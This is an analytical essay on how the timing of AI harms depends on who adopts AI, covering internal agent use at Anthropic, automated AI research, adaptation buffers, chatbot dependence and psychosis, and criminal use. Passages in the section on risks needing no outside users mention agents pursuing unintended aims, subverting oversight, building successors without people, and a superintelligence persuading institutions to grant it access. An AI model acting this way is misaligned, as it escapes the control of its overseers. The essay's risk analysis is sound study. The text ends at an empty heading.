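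"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that the effects of AI will arrive gradually, because its benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. If so, regulators, employers and courts would see early cases of harm while there was still time to respond.

More recent figures still show a wide gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that language models could speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but that use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, affected only 33%. AI's share of American work hours had risen to 6.3% by May 2026, well above the essay's range but still small.

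### Individuals ahead of their institutions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI systems to start rapidly improving themselves within two to ten years, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay a vendor, connect the software to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can get a second opinion by typing a treatment plan into ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

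These figures show that an institution's purchases are a poor guide to whether its staff use AI. They don't show that doctors have handed decisions to AI, because someone who asked ChatGPT once would count the same as someone who asks about every patient. A faulty hospital-wide tool affects every patient it screens, while a chatbot's wrong answer to a doctor's question affects one patient, and the doctor can reject it. But nobody validates a doctor's private use of a chatbot, so a pattern of errors like the one in Epic's tool might go unnoticed for longer.

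The group also disputes measuring AI's influence by work hours. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that US officials might have used AI to set tariffs, noting that popular chatbots suggested a similar formula when asked. The government denied it. If the reports were right, a single session would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the hours spent using AI.

Users of an existing product can also receive a risky update without choosing it. In mid-2025, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after its developer released an untested update. The developer briefly withdrew Grok and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it for factual questions.

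*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, argues that population surveys miss much of the heaviest use. These surveys ask people about their own habits, so they leave out programmatic use, in which a company's software sends requests to a model automatically. A firm could process a million documents with AI overnight without adding any hours to a survey of workers' AI use. Averages also hide heavy users. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it, compared with roughly five and a half hours for the average American who uses AI at work.

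Oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she objects that we can learn little about the technology itself from how slowly institutions move, and that AI could cause a catastrophe while most organisations are still deciding whether to buy it. Her main example is a malicious person who uses AI to make a pathogen.

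### Harms that depend on the average adopter

Slow average adoption delays some of AI's harms a great deal and others hardly at all. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the risks as if they all had the same timetable. The table applies this distinction to six cases. The distinction is an inference from how each harm arises, and no study has tested it directly.

| Harm | Whose adoption matters most | Effect of slow average adoption |
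|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs across an occupation | Typical employers | Delays the harm |
| Cover letters stop being informative | Most applicants in a field | Delays the harm until a critical mass forms |
| Bad medical advice | Individual doctors and patients | Limits the number of cases, but some occur early |
| A government policy based on a chatbot's error | A few officials | Little effect |
| A pathogen made with AI's help | A few malicious people | Little effect |
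| An AI company loses control of its own model | The company itself | No direct effect |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for jobs. One employer that adopts AI early cannot reduce demand for accountants across a country, and others need time to reorganise before they can follow. Their critics have the stronger argument where a few people can cause most of the damage, as in the earlier example of 1,000 malicious users.

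Slow adoption might still delay the last kind of harm indirectly. If few customers paid for AI, companies would have less money to train more capable models. The delay would be smaller if investors kept funding development because they expected later sales.

### AI companies as the first adopters

The AI Futures Project identifies AI companies, governments and the military as the adopters that matter most. AI companies face the fewest obstacles to adoption because their staff are skilled, little regulation covers what they do internally, and they can use new models before anyone else can buy them. A company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, is called internal deployment.

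The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio reached 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Reports differ on when the agents' hours first exceeded the employees' hours. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives March, while *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, gives May.

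According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), Wilmers and colleagues counted the running time of sessions that employees directed, excluded waits longer than 30 minutes, and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. Six agent hours per employee hour therefore means 240 agent hours per employee per week, or between one and two agents running day and night. Shorter waits apparently still count, so the agents did not necessarily do six times as much work as the staff. The ratio would be higher if it included agents that run without an employee directing them.

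A change like this is too small to show up in national averages. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees. If each works 40 hours a week, six agent hours for every employee hour comes to about 840,000 agent hours a week. That is roughly 0.013% of the hours that 160 million employed Americans would work on the same schedule.

As the agents' hours grew, engineers came to submit about five times as many code changes as they had six months earlier. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters added much more code. Engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. However, adoption was not random. Engineers who expected to gain most may have adopted first, so later adopters may see a smaller increase. More code does not necessarily mean better products, either.

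At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. About a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. But the company roughly tripled in size in a year, while technical staff fell only from 61% to 56% of the workforce. If all these changes cover about the same period, the number of junior technical staff still rose by around 80%. The study provides evidence that Anthropic recruited differently as it grew, but little evidence that it shed junior workers.

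Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, because it appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it is growing fast and makes its own agents. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the study, had concluded in July that AI had not yet significantly affected the American labour market, Fortune (2026) reported. Both findings can be true, because one company's experience barely affects national figures.

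Customers may be starting to follow. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise people's roles. That need to reorganise supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most workplaces change slowly.

### Human attention as the bottleneck

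As agents took on more work at Anthropic, people struggled to keep up with them. Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and employees began building tools to monitor their agents' work.

The study also estimated how long a person would need just to read a week of output from their agents. The results were 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research (Hochstein 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours corresponds to about 6.4 million words. An engineer who read for a full 40-hour week would get through about 9% of that output.

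People can supervise an agent without reading everything it produces. Tests can catch faulty code, and another agent can review a long log and flag anything unusual. But supervision then depends on the tests and the reviewing agent, which may miss the same problems as the agent it checks.

### Risks that need no outside users

AI companies also use agents to develop new AI. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models.

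METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers, and AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

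Some risks can therefore arise before any customer uses a model. An agent that writes training code could introduce a flaw into the next model, which might then help to build the one after it. Agents may also sometimes pursue aims their developers did not intend, and The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that these rare cases could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

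Automated research could also improve AI capabilities faster than safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes several metrics for tracking this, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. Someone could also steal a model and use its capabilities before the company releases it.

Outsiders would struggle to see such problems develop. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. It also warns that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

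Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that the process will be continuous but expects it to be very fast. Claude's share grew from under 1% to 26% in six months, which shows that gradual change can be quick, but not how much further the trend will go or whether capabilities will rise in proportion.

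An AI company that uses its own model has already deployed it. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that risk comes from deployment, slow adoption elsewhere would not protect against the risks of this internal use. Their argument is stronger for problems that spread beyond the company. To do great damage outside, an AI system would need access to money, infrastructure or people willing to act for it. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could persuade institutions to remove barriers to that access, but this assumes a level of ability that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt AI will reach.

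### Adaptation buffers

Some dangerous capabilities appear first in the most advanced models at a few companies and become widely available later. The time available to prepare for them depends on the length of this interval, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025).

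The buffer ends because the cost of matching a fixed level of performance falls quickly, even as the best models cost more and more to train. Toner writes that a task may need a world-class computing cluster at first and run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. To keep a capability from criminals indefinitely, a government would have to monitor more and more people and increasingly ordinary equipment.

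A simple calculation shows what determines the length of the buffer. If a capability costs C to reproduce at first, the cost halves every h months, and attackers can afford c, they can reproduce it after

h × log₂(C/c) months

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost of reproducing a capability starts at $100 million and attackers can spend $10,000. If the cost halves every three months, the buffer lasts about 40 months. If it halves every two months, the buffer lasts about 27. At the slower rate, attackers with $100,000 would get the capability ten months sooner than those with $10,000. The formula assumes that attackers have to reproduce the capability themselves. Theft or an early public release of a model could end the buffer at once.

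Toner also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders almost no buffer. Late warnings also reduce the time defenders have to prepare, because they can use a buffer only once they know what is coming. If a company discovers a dangerous capability during internal deployment and keeps it secret for six months, outside defenders lose six months of preparation. Toner therefore favours better forecasting, including trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She also supports limited delays before developers release the most capable models openly.

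Defenders must then use the time. Toner's examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their cybersecurity, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued for this kind of preparation, because controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes harder as more developers can build them. Narayanan and Kapoor also centre their policy on resilience, despite expecting slower change.

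Slow institutions can make a buffer less useful. If a power company needs three years to replace vulnerable software and attackers will have a new hacking tool in two, the company will be exposed for a year. The caution that delays harm from a hospital's own use of AI could also delay its defences against harm from other people's use of it. If AI progress doubled in speed, defenders might face several new threats in the time they had expected to spend on one.

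Toner does not extend the idea to the risk that AI systems escape human control. She argues that societies have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. If an AI company lost control of a system internally, the harm could begin before the capability was widely available, and perhaps before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

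## Harms to the people who use AI themselves

People who use AI may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, sink deeper into a delusion while talking to one, or lose a skill they no longer practise. Three plausible accounts of who suffers these harms imply different timetables for when they appear.

Early adoption may be risky, for instance because the first users meet a chatbot before its makers have fixed the worst faults. Harm per user would then be highest soon after release. Alternatively, heavy use may cause the harm, regardless of when a person started, and harm would keep growing with the hours people spend using AI even after the number of users levelled off. Or the people most at risk may be those who are ill, lonely or otherwise vulnerable. Many of them start late, so early experience would make AI look safer than it turns out to be. One person can be an early adopter, a heavy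 user and lonely, so a study that measures only one of these can't show which caused the harm.

### Emotional dependence on ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional dependence in spring 2025. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user asking for support or the chatbot using a pet name. They focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode, and compared a random sample of them with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

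Even among some 6,000 English-speaking power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional cues. Each kind of cue appeared regularly only in the tenth of users who showed it most, a few of whom showed it in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use was therefore much rarer than heavy use. For most people, the rate of these cues stayed flat or fell over the following weeks, while for a small group it rose. In a survey of 4,076 voice users, power users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not.

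*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second study, a randomised trial, in full. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned each one to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the participant liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts the rest of life.

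On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also had less contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. At the end, participants assigned to voice chatbots were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed for the same amount of time each day, though this advantage faded among people who used the chatbot for longer.

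The clearest pattern was that participants who used ChatGPT more each day finished the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, and reported more problematic use. Phang and colleagues found the significant changes in dependence and social contact among the heaviest users. But the average participant spent only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user about 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to one for hours.

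### Whether heavy use makes people lonely

Fang and colleagues chose which chatbot each participant used, but participants decided how long to use it beyond the five-minute minimum. Long conversations might leave less time for friends. Lonely people might also talk for longer, or a bereavement during the month might both isolate someone and lead them to use the chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for participants' initial loneliness, but this doesn't account for anything that happened afterwards.

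Participants randomly assigned the engaging voice used the AI for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than those assigned to type. If time alone caused loneliness, the engaging-voice group should have ended up lonelier. However, the trial can't show whether time causes loneliness, because its main comparisons hold time constant and a voice may itself affect loneliness.

Longer studies suggest that chatbot use and loneliness may influence each other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. An increase in social chatbot use predicted a later increase in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more, but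 chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, even small increases in use made a difference to loneliness, which would mean the effect is not limited to heavy users.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to continue, and continued use was associated with less in-person time with others and lower wellbeing. The effect through continued use was small, with a person one standard deviation above average in early intensity scoring about 0.03 standard deviations lower on later wellbeing. The researchers measured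 later chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so low wellbeing could have come before the continued use and reduced time with others.

Whether AI use becomes a problem may depend more on why people use it than on how much. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned 114 American adults in August 2024 and again a year later. People with a stronger initial desire for company, escape, entertainment or practical help from AI later reported more problematic use. In separate statistical models, using AI for emotional purposes accounted for 77% of the link between wanting company and later problems, and frequency of use accounted for 22%.

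This evidence is weaker than it looks. Suh and colleagues measured the purpose of use and the problems at the same time, and the two measures overlap. The measure of purpose includes using AI to manage one's feelings, and the problem scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Serious problems were also rare, with only seven of the 114 people scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

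In 2024, an earlier research team had assigned some of the same participants to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while others carried on as usual. A year later, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. However, the groups had only 69 and 45 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

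The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that varied the chatbot's behavior. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior. They then assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

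Compared with versions that avoided a relationship, the relationship-seeking versions raised people's sadness by six points on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

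A chatbot's design can therefore increase attachment in ordinary adults within a month, with about ten minutes of use a day. This doesn't require heavy use or unusual vulnerability, although either might make the consequences worse. Before the experiment, heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or emotional support from AI, which helps explain why the amount and purpose of use are so hard to separate.

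### Delusions and suicidal crises

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. One category covered psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, and mania, a state of abnormally high energy and little need for sleep.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week, if there are 800 million users |
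|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The conversions in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* imply the figure of 800 million users. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

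OpenAI warns that the estimates may change substantially, because these conversations are rare and hard to detect. As an invented example, suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 4,000 of everyone else would flag about 560,000 people, or 0.07% of users. More than a third of those flagged would be false alarms. The detector would also miss people in crisis who never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

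Even perfect detection of psychosis and suicidal thoughts among ChatGPT's users would not measure the harm caused by AI, because some people have these problems whether or not they use a chatbot. Conversations with ChatGPT may have made these users worse, helped them or made no difference. A change in the mix of users could also raise the shares who have these problems.

Chatbots also change over time. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% across these areas. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the share of responses that met those standards rose from 27% to 92%. If better responses prevent harm, vulnerable people who adopted the chatbot before the update faced more risk than those who adopted it afterward. However, OpenAI tested the chatbot's answers but did not measure what happened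 to users. Updates can also make a chatbot worse, as one did earlier in 2025 when it made ChatGPT sycophantic.

Clinical records come closer to measuring harm because they can link a patient's chatbot use to a change in symptoms. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States searched their records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The results appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Lee's Korean summary, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026), reports that the researchers searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words and read those of patients with a psychosis diagnosis.

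The researchers judged that a chatbot had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013%. In 18 of these cases it had amplified distorted beliefs the patient already held, and in three it had apparently triggered symptoms in patients who previously had none.

This share is about a fifth of OpenAI's 0.07%, although one would expect psychiatric patients to be at greater risk than ChatGPT users in general. But OpenAI's figure includes anyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause, while Vanderbilt's includes only patients whose notes connect a chatbot to worse symptoms. As Lee points out, chatbot use doesn't appear in the notes when clinicians don't ask about it, so the true share may be higher.

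Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots in everyday ways. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people are more vulnerable at this stage of illness. This isn't evidence that early adopters are more vulnerable, because a first episode can begin years after a person first uses a chatbot.

Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found several whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, mostly by worsening delusions (Aarhus University, *New research*). Such cases appeared in the records more often over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the group, told NR Times that part of the rise probably reflects greater staff awareness and that many more cases have probably gone undetected (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*). The increase is therefore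 poor evidence that later users are more vulnerable than earlier ones.

Individual cases often involve very heavy use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 19 people whose chats included signs of delusional thinking, such as theories of faster-than-light travel or a belief that the AI was sentient. They had exchanged about 391,000 messages with chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 each. But mania can keep someone awake and talking all night, so heavy use may be a symptom as well as a cause. Other causes may also be present, as in the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, where both substance use and the chatbot may have contributed.

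The risk of psychosis may also depend on the combination of heavy use and vulnerability. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities and way of using a chatbot interact with the chatbot's tendency to flatter and to invent facts. If so, vulnerable people who use chatbots only occasionally and healthy people who use them heavily may both be at little risk. This remains a hypothesis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the reported cases can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

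### Loss of skill

People can also lose an ability by leaving it to AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The AI highlighted possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The doctors still performed some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare their unaided work from the three months before AI was introduced with that from the three months after.

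Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Something other than lost skill might explain the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but patients may have differed in other ways. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The study also had no group of doctors who never received AI, so other changes over the same winter could have contributed.

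Ehsan and colleagues followed cancer specialists' use of AI for a year. According to Suh and colleagues' summary, the study found that immediate improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. A hospital that measures its doctors only while they are using AI may see better results throughout and discover the loss only when the AI fails or is unavailable, possibly years after adoption.

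None of the three accounts fits loss of skill well. The Polish doctors were neither beginners nor vulnerable in any ordinary sense, and they encountered AI because their centres adopted it. The study didn't compare doctors by how heavily they relied on AI. The danger may also change later, because doctors who train with AI from the start may never fully acquire the skill that earlier doctors could lose. This is an inference, since the two studies followed professionals who were already trained.

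### Teenagers, older people and people with mental illness

Many teenagers use AI companions, but there is little evidence on how this affects them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 national survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits over the deaths of young users. But their own experiment and the year-long surveys described above enrolled only adults, so the modest average effects they found may not hold for minors.

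Among adults, younger people are more likely to seek emotional support from AI, but older users seem to become more dependent on it. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, the odds of having sought companionship or support fell by about 2% for each year of age, so a 60-year-old's odds were less than half those of a 20-year-old. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, older participants were more emotionally dependent at the end. Suh and colleagues found that age was the only personal characteristic that reliably predicted problematic use.

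If that pattern holds among people over 65, most of whom do not yet use chatbots, late adopters could have a higher hazard rate. But only four of the 114 people Suh and colleagues followed were over 65. Their result comes mostly from comparing people in their thirties with people in middle age.

Mental illness covers too many conditions to serve as a single risk factor. The hospital studies suggest danger for some people with psychosis, whereas Suh and colleagues found no significant link between having any mental health condition and later problematic use. About half of their participants reported a condition at the start, but these participants, who were of most interest, were more likely to drop out (74% of those who dropped out had a condition, against 47% of those who stayed).

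Isolation may predict who is harmed by companion chatbots better than diagnosis does. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes earlier research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. This could mean that chatbots harm isolated people most, or that people who were already unhappy sought more support.

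### Which studies recorded when people started

Testing whether early adopters suffer more requires knowing when each person began. Few of these studies recorded it.

| Source | What the researchers recorded | Can it speak to early adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues, platform study | Nothing about users' earlier familiarity with AI | No |
| Fang and colleagues | How often people had used various chatbots before | Only by separating experienced users from new ones |
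| Suh and colleagues | Use and motives from mid-2024 onwards | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues | When each centre introduced AI | No, because the study compares periods and not early and late adopters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Length of use, in three bands | Partly |
| *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) | Length of use, for 64 of 185 reports | Partly |

Fang and colleagues found that people who had already used companion chatbots became more dependent on ChatGPT during the trial. These people may have been early adopters, but they may equally have been lonelier or more drawn to that kind of conversation. The researchers didn't ask them when they had started using companion chatbots.

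In the Character.AI survey, 49.5% of the original participants had used the service for more than a year. Length of use did not significantly predict how intensively people used the chatbots a year later, how much they confided in them or whether they continued. This is mild evidence against the idea that long-standing users become more involved with chatbots than newer users do. But Zhang and colleagues collected their first answers over a whole year, so "more than a year" could describe someone who began in 2022 or in 2024. They also excluded anyone with a month's use or less, so they missed people who quickly gave up.

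*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* collects 185 accounts of mental health harm from users and people close to them. Where the length of use was available, the median was 12 months, and the middle half of cases ranged from 5 to 24 months. The harm was therefore not limited to people's first weeks with a chatbot. But without the same information about unharmed users, we can't tell whether any length of use is especially risky.

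A survey taken on a single day also can't separate the effects of early adoption from those of long use, because the people who started earliest have also used the chatbot longest. A better study would compare people who joined in different years, each after the same number of months, though the groups would still have used different versions of the chatbot. OpenAI already tracks how people's message counts grow after they sign up, so it probably has the dates needed to make this comparison for its crisis estimates.

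## Criminal users, their victims and late-moving defenders

The timing of harm to bystanders, such as fraud victims who have never used a chatbot, depends on when offenders adopt AI and how well their targets defend themselves. A few offenders can harm many people, though a survey of AI adoption would count them as only a handful of users. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the organisations it served, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

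National totals for such harm are rough. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja et al., 2026) cites figures showing that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. That is roughly 5% of the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. Victims can't always tell whether a chatbot wrote the message that fooled them, so the complaints probably miss many cases. Some victims who did report AI might have lost the money to an ordinary scam anyway.

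### Reasons to adopt early or late

Criminals have fewer constraints than most organisations. A fraudster needs no approval from a purchasing department or a data protection officer, and loses little from errors. If a chatbot spoils 500 of 10,000 scam messages, the other 9,500 may still work, whereas a hospital could not accept that error rate in its prescriptions.

Many criminals already have methods that make money. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two Scottish universities, compares cybercrime to a collection of small technology start-ups. Most offenders copy or buy ready-made scripts and services, so a lack of coding skill rarely holds them back. They have more trouble moving stolen money, managing customers and avoiding detection. They also have no outside investors to pay for experiments, and police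 or rivals may shut down a new scheme before it grows. On this account, criminals have little reason to adopt AI unless it works better than the cheap tools they already use.

### Evidence from underground forums

Sundriyal and colleagues looked for mentions of AI in fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web (sites reachable only through anonymity software). They collected 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026. They grouped nine communities into six stages of a fraud, from hacking tools to money laundering, and searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

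Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30%, mentioned AI. The monthly number rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but 62% of all mentions came from the hacking community. The community devoted to defrauding banks first mentioned AI in May 2024, 18 months after the release. The money laundering community followed in February 2025, 27 months after the release.

These delays, which look like an adoption curve for criminals, are based on only three mentions of AI in the banking community and five in the laundering community. The communities' small size explains only part of the shortage, since they would have produced about 19 and 33 mentions if they had mentioned AI as often as the forum as a whole.

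The dates are less certain. If three mentions fell at random over the 38 months after ChatGPT's release, the first would take 18 months or longer about one time in seven. With five mentions, the first would take 27 months or longer only about one time in 500, so chance is unlikely to explain the delay among launderers. This calculation treats the mentions as independent, though several could come from one conversation.

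Counting mentions of AI on forums also doesn't measure how much criminals use it. A fraudster who has a chatbot translate a message has no reason to post about it, and someone who names ChatGPT may only be discussing the news.

A small group of people links the stages. Sundriyal and colleagues found that the 8.8% of accounts active in three or more stages wrote 48.4% of the content. If these people learn to use AI well, they could quickly bring it into the later stages, regardless of what the average member does.

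Hughes and colleagues read more of what offenders wrote about their experience. They drew 97,895 threads from the Centre's archive of cybercrime forums, all started between November 2022 and December 2025. Their search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt", so this total does not measure interest in AI. They analysed about 3,200 threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

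Beginners got little from AI. Members with some skill used chatbots to check errors and write routine code, often for legal jobs or hobbies, and said that a person had to understand programming to spot the mistakes. Chatbots advertised for crime drew curiosity, but there were few reports of success with them. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT.

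AI made more difference to schemes that were already automated and earned little per attempt. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, run fake social media accounts and keep up conversations in romance scams. These were old offences on a larger scale, and they still took considerable human effort.

Other people's adoption of AI also hurt some of these schemes. Spam sites lost visitors when Google began putting AI summaries above its search results. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots instead, and that exposure to AI-generated content had made potential victims more suspicious.

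Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July 2026 and found that the timing had changed. Criminals on the forums had begun to adopt Claude for coding in large numbers in January, at about the same time as the software industry. Many then complained that they had finished a project with AI's help but could not make money from it.

Hughes and colleagues also used a language model to sort the threads. It labelled 1.9% as discussions of personally using "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it). The researchers checked and found that the specific labels were almost always wrong, so the 1.9% can't be used as a rate of criminal use.

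Hughes and colleagues studied forums that are open to anyone, which leaves out invitation-only groups and people who keep a profitable method to themselves. They respond that useful criminal tools have usually led to a trade in guides and services, and they found no such market for using AI agents to run criminal operations. This is reasonable evidence about the wider underground, but weaker evidence about a closed group that does not want to sell anything.

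### What AI companies and investigators see

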